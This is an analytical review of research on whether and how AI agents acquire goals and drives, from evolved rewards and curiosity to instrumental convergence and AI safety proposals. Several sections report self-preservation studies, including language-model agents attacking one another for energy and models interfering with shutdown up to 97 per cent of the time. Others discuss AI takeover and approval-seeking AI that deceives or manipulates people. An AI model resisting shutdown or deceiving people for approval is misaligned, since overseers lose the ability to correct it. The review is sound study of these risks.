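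Even judged only as imitation, the models' grasp of human motives was uneven. *MOTIVEBENCH* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on 600 multiple-choice questions about 200 situations, classified by Maslow's levels. The questions asked why somebody did something or what they would do next. The best model, GPT-4o, answered about 81 per cent correctly, while human annotators agreed with the intended answers on 93 per cent of the questions. Far stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems.

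Ten of the stronger models averaged 79 per cent on physiological needs, 77 on safety, 68 on love and belonging, 70 on esteem and 77 on self-actualisation. The models did worst on love and belonging, whereas scores should have fallen steadily towards the top of the hierarchy if abstract needs were simply harder to understand. Yong and colleagues suggest that writers often leave feelings about relationships implicit, which makes them harder to learn from text.

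One question Yong and colleagues asked concerns a country singer touring barbecue restaurants in Texas who wants to connect with her audience. People predicted that she would write a song about the tour. GPT-4o predicted that she would organise a charity concert, although the description didn't mention raising money. The researchers found that the model often overestimated how rational and high-minded people are. Asking models to reason step by step generally made their answers worse, perhaps because people judge such cases by intuition.

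Answering these questions correctly requires knowledge of human motives, but a model could have that knowledge without sharing the motives, like the sociopaths Byrnes describes. Even a perfect score would therefore not be evidence that a model had needs, or that higher needs had grown out of lower ones.

### Starting from a list of instincts

The aintelope project set out to test something closer to the original question. A small group of volunteers started it in 2022 to build agents based on Byrnes's theory of the brain. They collected more than 60 candidate instincts, mostly from neuroscience, and planned to put some of them into simple simulated agents. They hoped to show that a few instincts could produce complex behaviour, shorten training and lead agents to help one another.

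By early 2024 the project had a simulated savanna, agents that could have several instincts at once, and a grant from the Foresight Institute for two of its members. The *aintelope project update* from that time describes experiments on learning speed and alignment but gives no results, so it doesn't show whether agents with instincts learned faster or came to help each other. The team spent much of the year rewriting code, registering a company and finding money, which is common in volunteer research and isn't evidence against the idea.

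Two members later developed tests for agents. *The Firemaker* (Pihlakas, 2023) extended a set of simple grid worlds from the AI company DeepMind to hold several agents with several objectives each. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) proposed a set of safety tests on themes from biology and economics, such as keeping bodily quantities in balance and sharing resources. These tests can check whether an agent neglects one need while pursuing another, as the strict office robot did. But an agent could do well on them even if its designer wrote in every objective, so they measure how it sets priorities and do not test whether it could acquire a new goal.

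## Whether abstract goals need survival drives at all

Agents modelled on Maslow's hierarchy start with survival because an animal has to stay alive before it can do anything else. But natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, and an animal that cared only about food and temperature might not leave the most. Researchers can use simulated evolution to see which drives emerge and whether they all concern survival.

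### Drives that evolve

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. The agents lived among plants they could eat and carnivores that could eat them. Each agent inherited two neural networks, one that chose its actions and one that evaluated its situation. When an action improved the evaluation, the agent became more likely to repeat it. The evaluating network stayed the same throughout the agent's life, so an agent that inherited a liking for carnivores would learn to approach them and probably leave no offspring. Populations that combined learning with evolution did better than populations with only one. Natural selection can therefore produce a reward function without a designer having to write it.

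Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev (2001), in *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, gave their agents two needs, energy and reproduction, and studied how evolution would set priorities between them. They started with 200 agents in a row of 900 cells, where patches of grass appeared at random. An agent could see only its own cell and the two beside it, and it died when its energy R reached zero. Two signals indicated how pressing each need was:

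hunger = (R₀ − R) / R₀, or 0 if R is above R₀

urge to mate = R / R₁, or 1 if R is above R₁

R₀ is a comfortable energy level, and R₁ is half of it. As energy rises from a tenth of R₀ to three-quarters of R₀, hunger falls from 0.9 to 0.25 and the urge to mate rises from 0.2 to 1.

All the agents began with instincts to eat any grass they saw and to mate with any neighbour. The two signals had no effect at first because their connections to the rest of the network had zero strength, but mutation and the mixing of parents' genes could change all 63 connections. The signals' connections evolved so that agents short of energy stopped trying to mate and well-fed agents looked for partners. Agents in comparison populations lacked these signals and tried to mate whenever they met a neighbour, even though each attempt used ten times as much energy as eating.

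| Chance of grass appearing in a cell at each step | With the signals | Without the signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | Died out | Died out |
| 1 in 200 | Survived | Died out |
| 1 in 20 | Survived in larger numbers | Survived |

The result looks like Maslow's prepotency, in which more basic needs take priority, and nobody programmed that order. But Burtsev and colleagues had built in both needs, the signals for them and the first instincts, so the result doesn't explain how needs originate, only how evolution can set priorities among them.

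Other simulations let the rewards themselves evolve. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), each agent inherits its parent's reward function with small mutations, uses it for reinforcement learning, and dies of hunger or old age. Food became rewarding. In some cases movement became strongly rewarding too, although this reward could make agents too active to forage efficiently.

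### Why the best reward differs from fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, searched for the reward that would make a learning agent most successful. The agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness, the score by which the researchers judged it, went up by one for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. These were the numbers in the best one:

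| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent lost 0.04 less reward per step if it had drunk. Every reward function that beat the best one based on food alone penalised thirst in this way, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. Agents given a much larger reward for drinking avoided thirst but ate too seldom. With unlimited time, a reward for food alone might have been enough, since value would spread from food back to water as it did from the dock to the corridor, but the agent's short life limited the experience it could gain for this to happen.

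In a second experiment, the food was inside closed boxes and escaped almost as soon as a box opened, so the agent had to open a box and eat at the next step. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions still favoured opening boxes, by giving a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them, so they had already learned to do this when food appeared.

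In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) compare this evolved reward with the shaping rewards that Ng and his colleagues studied. The influence of a shaping reward fades as the agent learns, so a shaping reward for opening boxes would have helped only if its influence had lasted until the food arrived. The evolved reward doesn't fade. Selection favored it because opening boxes led to food, but the agent valued opening boxes for its own sake from birth.

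This is a second way for a means to become an end, and it may explain why people are born with ends that have little to do with their own bodies. It isn't much use to the office robot, because the researchers found the reward by comparing many lifetimes and the robot has only one in which to acquire an interest in maps.

### Curiosity and competence

According to Singh and colleagues, most psychologists came to reject Hull's explanation of curiosity, that animals learn to value exploring because it leads to food. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children start exploring so soon after birth that they have had little opportunity to learn that it leads to anything. Exploring also keeps its appeal without further pairing with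 food, unlike a conditioned reinforcer. Evolution probably favoured curiosity because it helped animals survive, but an animal can explore without survival as its goal.

A third experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how much such a drive can help. A simulated bird searched for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. It couldn't see the worm until it got there, and whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird planned its route with a learned model of its world, but the model had no way to represent where it had already looked. If the only reward was for eating, the bird got stuck, because the model kept predicting worms where it had found them before. It averaged about one worm in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random averaged 61. With the best reward, the average was 409. The formula for that reward was

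r = 0.147 × E + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where E is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. An action it took there one step ago earns nothing. An action it last took two steps ago earns 0.49, and after a hundred steps the figure is 0.98. Eating adds only 0.15. The bird ate the most when its reward was mainly for something other than food.

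With this reward, the office robot would keep driving around even if its battery never ran out. It would also ignore an accurate floor plan, because the plan doesn't change how long ago the robot last turned left at the lifts. So its goal would be unrelated to survival but still concrete, since a simple counter can measure it.

Engineers have tried many other curiosity rewards. Some pay the agent for being surprised, which can go wrong if part of the world is unpredictable. A robot rewarded for surprise might spend its life in front of a faulty lamp whose flicker it can never predict. A competence reward, which pays the agent for getting better at something, avoids this problem. Cédric Colas and colleagues review agents that use such rewards to set their own goals in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022). One common design works like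 this:

1. The agent chooses a goal that it can describe, usually the one on which its success rate is changing fastest.
2. It tries to reach the goal.
3. It checks for itself whether it succeeded, and gives itself a reward of 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't.
4. It uses the reward to improve its behaviour for that goal, updates its success rate and chooses again.

With the invented figures below, the office robot would practise reaching the annexe.

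| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the dock | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Reach the annexe | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Open the locked storeroom | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Predict the faulty lamp | 50% | 50% | 0 |

An agent with thousands of possible goals can't try each one often enough to fill in such a table. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), Loris Gaven and colleagues trained a language-model agent to estimate its chance of success at a goal from its experience with similar goals. Theirs was the only method they tested that led the agent to master all of a large and changing set of goals.

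These agents need no survival drive, and the goals they describe in words can be fairly abstract. But each goal matters to them only while they are improving at it. A robot of this kind would map the building until it could do so reliably and then lose interest, like the drivers in Allport's example. Its lasting goal is improvement, which its designer wrote into the reward.

Curiosity may also fail to produce the behaviour an agent needs. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) points out that an agent rewarded for novelty may abandon behaviour that helps it survive for something newer. A drive to explore won't necessarily lead it to have offspring either. In nature, selection would remove such agents. But a robot could survive being much more curious than any animal if its owners repaired and recharged it.

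### Finding things out without curiosity

*Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a capable agent need not end up valuing knowledge for itself, even if curiosity is useful. The agent can instead estimate how much a piece of information would help with whatever it already wants, and look for it only when that is worth the effort.

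Decision theory has a standard way to calculate what information is worth. Suppose the near dock is free half the time. A trip there is worth 10 to the robot if the dock is free and nothing if it isn't, while the far dock is always free and worth 6. Without checking, the near dock has an expected value of 5, so the robot goes to the far one and gets 6. If it could check first, it would get 10 half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 8. Checking therefore adds 2, and the robot should do it if the effort subtracts less than that. Once the robot has a permanent battery, neither dock is worth anything to it, so the information isn't either.

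An obvious objection is that nobody can calculate the benefit of a discovery in advance. A person may dig up an odd patch of soil out of curiosity and find treasure. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* replies that an agent could learn from past cases that odd things sometimes turn out to be valuable, and adopt a policy of investigating them when that takes little effort. It would behave much like a curious person without enjoying discovery or wanting to enjoy it. Similarly, a good chess player protects pawns as a means to winning the game.

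The bird experiment supports part of this argument. The bird needed a reward for exploring because its model couldn't represent where it had looked. If it had known that a new worm never appears where it has just eaten the last one, it could have planned a search with food as its only goal. Singh and colleagues think a major function of intrinsic rewards is to make up for an agent's limited abilities or short life. They cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who similarly concluded that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by valuing only the number of its descendants, but one that doesn't has reason to value eating and sex as well.

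Whether a useful activity becomes a goal in itself may depend partly on how limited the agent is. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* predicts that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, would most likely rely on calculation and might even replace an existing drive to explore with it. Nobody can test this prediction yet. The chapter also allows that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. An agent that can't calculate the benefit of every discovery would have a reason to keep its curiosity, and every agent built so far has this limit to some extent.

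### Survival as a means to something else

An agent's desire to stay alive can also come from its other goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevented it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into what he called the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same means. For self-preservation, one can set out the argument like this:

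1. The agent has a goal that extends into the future.
2. It chooses its actions by how much they help to achieve that goal.
3. If it is still running later, it will be able to do things that make success more likely.
4. It understands this.
5. Staying in operation doesn't cost the goal more than it gains.
6. The agent therefore has a reason to stay in operation, even if it places no value on its own existence.

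Suppose the office robot's only goal is to learn the building's layout, and its reward function doesn't include battery charge. It has 40 rooms left to map and enough power for ten. If it keeps driving, it will stop for good after ten rooms. Recharging first will let it map all 40, so it goes to the dock.

This robot starts with an abstract goal and keeps its battery charged in order to pursue it. Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot recharged for the same reason. To an observer, the mapping robot looks just like one built on Maslow's hierarchy, because it charges its battery before it works on its map. This is the clearest case against the idea that abstract goals have to be built on survival drives, since the agent needs no survival drive to behave as though it had one.

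The argument fails when its premises don't hold. If the robot's goal covers only the next hour, the robot has no use for its battery after that. If another robot will finish the map tonight, recharging adds nothing. The robot would even sacrifice itself if transmitting the finished map took its last charge. Bostrom notes that software agents that can copy themselves may care little about any particular body, and that keeping their goals unchanged could matter more to them than surviving. Byrnes expects agents with long-term aims to protect themselves in this way.

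Omohundro called these tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom thought the word misleading, because most people have good reasons to fill in a tax return but nobody has a drive to do it. The tendencies are also not primal drives as defined earlier, because they are means to other goals. An agent should drop them when they no longer serve those goals, whereas a primal drive keeps operating even when it serves no further purpose.

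That difference suggests reversing the permanent-battery test. The experimenter would let the robot finish its map, guarantee that no wall will ever move again, and see whether it still recharges. If it does, survival may have become a goal in itself. But the robot might also recharge so that it can keep checking the map, like an agent Bostrom imagines that wants exactly 32 paperclips and, after making them, keeps using resources to recount them in case it has made a mistake. To rule this out, the experimenter would also have to remove the robot's doubts about the map or make checking impossible.

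*There is only one goal or drive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view. It argues that everything in nature that looks like a goal, from reaching for food to attracting a mate, derives from self-perpetuation, because any organism that didn't put this first would disappear. This is a reasonable account of why animals have the goals they have. It doesn't follow that each animal pursues its goals for the sake of survival, and Singh and colleagues' agents opened boxes that had never contained food. The argument also depends on organisms having to maintain themselves, whereas a computer program can last for decades because people find it useful and copy it, whatever goals it has, if any.

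### Abstract goals learned from text

Training large language models offers a way to get abstract goals without a bodily variable such as hunger or battery charge. A model first learns to predict text, and it forms concepts of fairness and honesty because people write about them constantly. In preference training, people or other models then compare its answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

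Preference training avoids the difficulty that Turner raised about genes, which have to wire up the brain's rewards before the brain has any concept of fairness. When preference training begins, the model already has that concept, and a person who can recognise a fair answer decides what to reward. The abstract goal therefore comes from people and didn't grow from the agent's own simpler drives. If the result really is a goal, it shows that such drives aren't the only possible source of abstract goals.

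*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, looked for evidence of goals in language models. The researchers described 500 possible states of the world and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred. They then checked the answers for consistency by counting circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would be circular for a quarter of such triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent were. In general, larger models had more coherent preferences, and a single scale of values predicted their choices better.

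Some of those values emerged without anyone setting out to train them. In some comparisons, models valued AI systems, including themselves, above certain people. Mazeika and colleagues therefore regard the models as having value systems in a meaningful sense. But the questions forced the models to choose between two sentences, and choosing required no effort or sacrifice. The study is good evidence that large models evaluate abstract outcomes consistently, but much weaker evidence that they would work towards the outcomes they prefer.

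### Language models that face death

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami placed language-model agents on a grid where every action used energy and an agent died when its energy ran out. Unlike the agents that have Maslow's levels in their prompts, these had no instructions to value survival. They could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack one another.

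In Masumori and Ikegami's experiments, language-model agents shared energy and reproduced without being asked when energy was plentiful. When it was extremely scarce, some killed others for their energy, and the strongest models attacked in more than 80 per cent of cases. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. All complied when the route was safe, but only 33 per cent did when it crossed a lethal poison zone. The researchers conclude that training on human text gives models rules of thumb for survival.

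The poison result has at least two other possible explanations. Some agents may have turned back because dying would have ended their chance of delivering the treasure and completing the task. Others may have been continuing a familiar kind of story, in which characters avoid poison. An agent that had never read about death would be a better test of whether survival drives can arise by themselves, but it couldn't follow the instructions.

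In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before the models had finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown even when told not to, up to 97 per cent of the time in certain set-ups. The rate varied with the wording of the instructions, their position in the prompt, and whether the prompt evoked self-preservation.

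A commenter on the newsletter Human Progress took this kind of variation as a sign of role-play. Models that resist in one set-up comply in another, so the commenter saw no evidence of a model defending one objective in every set-up. This is a fair objection to a stable survival drive, but it is less convincing against survival as a means, since whether a model seeks survival for that reason should depend on the task.

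### What selection does and doesn't explain

*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), by the engineer and writer Eric Drexler, gives a general reason to doubt that these systems have survival drives. He revised it in January 2026 as *The Resource Frame*. Evolution acts on whole organisms, and one that fails to maintain itself leaves no descendants, so all of an animal's abilities developed under pressure to survive and reproduce. Training an AI system selects parameters that predict text or carry out tasks well, and nothing in that process rewards the system for continuing to exist.

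Drexler adds that much of what an organism must do is optional for an AI system. People can copy it, so it doesn't need to reproduce. Nor does it need to persist, since they can switch it on for a single task and then off again. A single application may consist of dozens of models that run briefly and then stop, so it is hard to say what would be preserving itself. He compares AI systems with domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, often leaving them less able to live in the wild.

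In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry responds to critics who say that deception is already emerging from training. He writes that genes have something like interests because what they do affects how many copies of them exist in the future. Deceiving somebody, however, doesn't affect how widely a language model spreads.

The argument from selection is a good reason to doubt that a language model has primal drives. Ackley and Littman's agents came to evaluate their surroundings in ways that kept them alive because agents that didn't left no descendants, and a language model has no such history. But the robot with the unfinished map also lacks that history, and it still heads for the dock. Drexler accepts Bostrom's reasoning for systems that act on final goals. He argues that many discussions omit this condition, and that a capable system can answer questions or make plans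 when asked without pursuing any goal of its own.

How reassuring this is depends on how people build and use the systems. A model that answers one question and stops gains little from continuing to run. An agent that works for days towards an outcome meets more of the conditions for instrumental convergence, and its developers may reward it for reaching that outcome despite obstacles. Drexler lists reinforcement learning of this kind among the ways systems might come to preserve themselves. He regards these risks as products of particular designs and thinks better designs could avoid them.

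Drexler also describes a "mimicry channel". Language models learn from the writing of people who want to live and who pursue power and resources, so a model can reproduce those patterns when its situation prompts them. In that sense, a model may have acquired survival behaviour from evolution indirectly. Drexler thinks such patterns depend more on context than a real drive would and are easier to change through training. This fits the finding that shutdown resistance varied with the wording of the prompt.

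Imitated behaviour can still be harmful, and calling it imitation doesn't settle what produces it in a given case. Two changes to an experiment like Masumori and Ikegami's could help show what produces it. One would describe the same rules without any words for life or death, so that an agent whose counter reaches zero simply takes no further turns. The other would ensure that removing the agent didn't affect its task, perhaps by making another agent certain to finish it.

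| Why the agent avoids removal | Neutral wording | Removal doesn't affect the task |
|---|---|---|
| It imitates people in its training text | Avoidance should weaken | Avoidance may continue |
| Survival is a means to its task | Avoidance should continue | Avoidance should stop |
| Survival is an end | Avoidance should continue | Avoidance should continue |

A capable model might recognise a story about death behind the neutral wording, so the first change would need several versions. An agent might also avoid removal for more than one reason. It might begin by imitating people, then learn during training that staying in operation helps it finish its tasks. Further training would then strengthen the habit, and by that stage the agent would be avoiding removal partly in order to finish its tasks.

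## Whether growing goals from drives would make AI safer

Many AI researchers care about how goals form because a powerful AI could do great harm by pursuing the wrong one. Some think that goals grown from drives would be safer than goals that come from a programmer or from text. They hope that an agent with several drives would pursue any one goal less single-mindedly, or that an agent with the right drives would come to care about people.

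### Drives that hold one another in check

Muraven thinks an agent built on his model is very unlikely to become a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. The agent's neglected needs would build up until they redirected its behaviour. He points out that even people deep in addiction still look for company. If an agent started to neglect its other goals, he expects people would have time to intervene, and he imagines some of them might work as therapists for artificial agents.

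Competing drives discourage an agent from neglecting any one of them, but they offer less protection against an action that serves them all. If the office robot took over the building's power supply and air conditioning, it could hold both its charge and its temperature at their set points, and its two drives wouldn't conflict. Since power and resources are useful for most goals, giving an agent more goals may only give it more reasons to acquire them. The robot would have no reason to consider the people who lose their air conditioning unless one of its drives concerned them.

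An agent that can change how much weight it gives each of its needs may stop balancing them, as some of Yang's agents did when they shifted nearly all the weight to killing enemies.

### Goals with a set point

Pihlakas, who developed some of the safety tests described earlier, favours a different limit, which is to give the agent a set point. An agent with a set point can have too much of something, instead of always gaining from more as a maximising agent does. His research collective, Three Laws, wants AI design to move from endless maximising towards keeping a healthy equilibrium.

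A set point limits how much of something an agent wants, but the agent may still go to great lengths to secure that amount. Suppose the robot's drive is the square of its deviation from its set points. On one evening in a hundred, the cleaners occupy the dock and leave the robot 10 units short of charge, which produces a drive of 100, or an average of 1 per evening. The robot could remove that risk by guarding the dock all afternoon, but guarding heats its motors. If they warm by 2 units, the resulting drive is 4, so the robot doesn't guard the dock. If they warm by only half a unit, the drive is 0.25, so the robot guards the dock and keeps the cleaners out.

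The set point still helps because it limits the robot's gain from guarding the dock to at most 1 per evening, so a modest penalty is enough to stop it. A robot that wanted as much charge as possible would have no such limit and might start collecting batteries. But the designer has to supply the penalty, and here nothing in the robot's drives represents the inconvenience to the cleaners.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can keep to goals of this kind. They gave two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, several simple tasks and ran ten trials of 100 steps with each model. At every step, the model received the history and replied with a number for each quantity it controlled. In the homeostatic tasks, it had to keep one or two quantities near a target while random changes pushed them up and down. It could add to a quantity but not subtract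 from it, so when a quantity was too high, the right response was to wait.

Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity, but with two they sometimes drove one of the quantities far past its target. The table shows part of a GPT-4o mini run in which each quantity had a target of 100.

| Step | Added to A | Added to B | A's distance from target | B's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −4 | −5 |
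| 12 | 0 | 5 | +3 | +33 |
| 31 | 0 | 15 | +6 | +309 |
| 35 | 0 | 35 | +6 | +418 |
| 47 | 0 | 85 | +2 | +1,038 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | +10,984 |

By the end of the run, B was 10,978 above its target, although the model was still managing A quite well. In another run, the same model kept both quantities fairly steady for about 40 steps and then let B rise to 227 above its target.

In a further task, more was always better but each extra unit was worth less, so the best plan was to split effort between two quantities. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku did so at first, then gave all ten units per step to one quantity and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models that balance was necessary improved performance, but even then GPT-4o mini finished one run with totals of 125 and 1,105. The models also had trouble harvesting a renewable resource. Claude took too much for the resource to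 regrow well, while GPT-4o mini took too little and fell into needless repetition.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose think these failures resemble those of a runaway optimiser and are evidence against the common assumption that language models are safer because they only predict text. They also suggest a more mundane explanation, that a model copies the pattern of its own recent answers. From step 31 of the run in the table, the amounts added to B were 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35, a sequence that is easy to continue. On that explanation, the model wasn't trying to get more of B. The task didn't require the history of earlier steps, so rerunning it without that history would help distinguish the two explanations.

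The tests don't show how common these failures are, because the researchers reported no overall scores and some trials went well to the end. The February 2026 revision still covers only these two models, which are far weaker than current ones. Nobody had trained the models on a homeostatic reward, and the targets appeared only in their instructions. The results are good evidence that telling a language model about a set point doesn't reliably make it keep to one, but weak evidence about agents like Keramati and Gutkin's, whose reward comes from the set points themselves. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training language models on rewards that level off or fall when there is too much of something.

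The results also cast doubt on the hope that several goals will limit one another, because the runaway behaviour appeared with two quantities but not with one.

### A drive for approval

Limits on how an agent pursues its goals would matter less if it wanted what people want. Muraven expects an agent to respond to human feedback if its starting drives include some desire for approval, because early needs stay active in his model.

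But an agent can get approval without deserving it. Suppose the office robot has a drive for approval, and the staff praise it whenever the map in reception looks complete. It could chart the last few rooms or draw in plausible rooms that don't exist. The staff would probably catch the robot, and their annoyance would teach it either to be more accurate or to invent rooms where nobody goes.

Byrnes describes a more extreme case in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). A superintelligent AI that wanted people to admire it could brainwash them, then alter their brains so that they could feel more admiration than any person can now. He thinks asking it to seek long-term approval would make matters worse, because it would then have a reason to take control of the future. An AI that wanted only immediate approval would tell people what they liked to hear. If they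 asked it for a plan to make AI safe, they would get one that sounded convincing whether or not it worked.

Muraven also accepts that his agents' goals would be hard to predict. Designers would then have to examine each agent separately, because two agents with identical drives might want different things. He proposes using this variety as a safeguard, by creating a society of many agents with different goals that would restrain one another as people do. That might work among agents of similar strength, but it would do little to restrain one much stronger than the rest. It also would not protect people if the agents found it easier to cooperate with one another than with humans.

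### Copying the process that forms human values

Pope argues that the surest way to reproduce human values is to reproduce the process that forms them. Nobody can write a complete description of what people value, but billions of people have acquired roughly human values by learning from inborn rewards. If an AI learned in the same way, its designers wouldn't need to define kindness or fairness in advance.

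The difficulty is knowing which parts of the process matter. Byrnes, who also wants to learn from human development, points out that human social drives have always operated in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed. For years, a child depends on adults to feed her, and they can physically stop what she is doing. She also gets to know other children, who can retaliate if she hurts them. An AI might have no body, learn in weeks what takes a child years, and soon be more capable than its teachers.

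Pope and Byrnes disagree about how complicated the inborn rewards are. If simple rewards are enough, as shard theory suggests, designers could leave out many details and still get something like human values. But if people's concern for one another depends on specialised circuits, an AI with simpler rewards might resemble the sociopaths Byrnes describes. Even a perfect copy of the process that forms human values would carry some risk, because that process has also produced cruel people.

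Castiglione Ferrari, in *Survival Egoism* (2019), proposes giving an AI the layered structure of the human mind but a different foundation. In this theory, the deepest layer of the human mind is a drive to preserve oneself and one's children. Further layers cover family, friends, city, country and finally humanity, and people value each group for what it contributes to their survival. The AI's layers would rest on something other than survival, such as a priority for helping humankind or the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people.

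Castiglione Ferrari argues that such an AI would never want to remove its foundation, since a radical change would mean the death of its present self. But the same resistance would preserve a bad foundation, and Castiglione Ferrari concedes that a programmer could choose an unethical one. The paper gives no method for building the layers. An AI needs a concept of harm before it can avoid harming people, so the new foundation is already abstract, and the proposal assumes the step that is hardest to explain. The theory is also hard to test on people, since it counts even suicide as an attempt at mental survival.

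### Three ways that human social drives could fail in an AI

Byrnes's own plan is more selective. He imagines an AI that learns as the brain does and pursues its reward ruthlessly, with no concern for people. He thinks the choice of reward function is the best opportunity to change this. People also learn from rewards, yet many are kind and honest, so some reward functions must produce agents that aren't ruthless.

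Byrnes would start with sympathy reward and approval reward. By itself, sympathy reward could lead a powerful AI to strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval reward counteracts this, because it leads people to take pride in being honest, following norms and respecting what others want. He would leave out the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering, which in the formula given earlier means fixing the stance towards other people at a positive value. But he worries that an AI without spite might be less able to simulate the feelings of people who have it.

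Byrnes once thought that compassion for distant strangers lasts because the brain stops revising it when nobody is present. He now thinks that this pause in learning produces phobias and caution, and that compassion requires a reward that responds to the belief that someone else is happy.

He discusses three ways the plan could fail. In the first, the AI cares about the wrong set of beings. People's inborn detectors reliably include family members and exclude bacteria, but people differ about the beings in between. Some care about flies, and somebody who has always ignored bees may start to care after reading an essay about them. An AI with too narrow a set would be indifferent to people, and one with too wide a set might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. If the office robot had a simple face detector, it might care about the portraits in the boardroom and ignore a cleaner in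 a dust mask.

Byrnes thinks ordinary machine learning can already provide good detectors for human faces and speech. He is inclined to tune them to people alone and let the AI protect animals because people want it to. But even with good detectors, an AI with humanlike drives might learn, as people sometimes do, to stop regarding people as people when their suffering became inconvenient.

The second danger is that decency may depend on a balance of power. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. If honesty in general works like this, it depends on at least a small chance of exposure, and a superintelligent AI could find lies that nobody would detect. An AI that behaved well only because it feared being caught would wait until it had a plan that was almost certain to succeed.

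Against this, Byrnes notices that he dislikes being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but doesn't much mind annoying somebody by disagreeing when he is confident he is right. He concludes that he is mainly protecting his self-image as an honest person. People also care how they would appear to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they don't plan to win the character's approval by brainwashing it. Such pride might persist even when one side is much more powerful than the other.

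The evidence from people with great power is mixed. Byrnes mentions the saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely, but he also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had extensive power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee depended on other people in ways that a superintelligent AI might not. Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way. His evidence is largely introspection, and he says he may be more anxious about honesty than most people.

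Byrnes compares two ways an AI could acquire a virtue. In the first, it learns to be proud of whatever a particular person admires, so it would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. In the second, it starts with a strong dislike of being confused. It enjoys gaining understanding, comes to admire people who explain things clearly, and then wants to be that kind of agent itself. An abstract goal thus grows out of a fairly simple drive, though not a bodily one. Byrnes prefers the second route, but he is unsure about parts of the mechanism and admits that the plan is convoluted. He also suspects that it appeals to him partly because it describes his own temperament.

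The third danger is that desires about outcomes will gradually crowd out virtues. An AI might want people to feel as much pleasure as possible and also want to respect social norms. It could satisfy both desires without ever breaking a norm, by shifting the norms a little at a time until people accepted heroin they would once have refused.

Byrnes replies that the AI's respect for people need not be short-sighted, since an AI capable of planning this far ahead could notice where the small changes were leading and object to them. He also argues that a very weak sympathy reward would have no effect and a very strong one would overwhelm everything else, so some strength in between should have a useful effect without overwhelming the AI's other motives. That doesn't quite follow, because sympathy might begin to overwhelm honesty before it was strong enough to do any good. Byrnes doesn't know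 the right strength. He considers the problem a real risk but not an unsolvable one, and he says the plan is still far from complete.

### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any current training method would give an AI the goals its designers intended. One of their main arguments in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) concerns human evolution. It goes roughly like this:

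1. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more descendants.
2. It produced people who want other things, such as sweet food and sex, because getting them used to lead to more descendants.
3. New technology separated those wants from having descendants. People now buy sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, and use contraception.
4. Training an AI similarly favours whatever internal machinery scores well, without settling what the AI will want.
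5. A very capable AI will have options that never arose in training, so its wants will separate from its designers' intentions too, perhaps disastrously.

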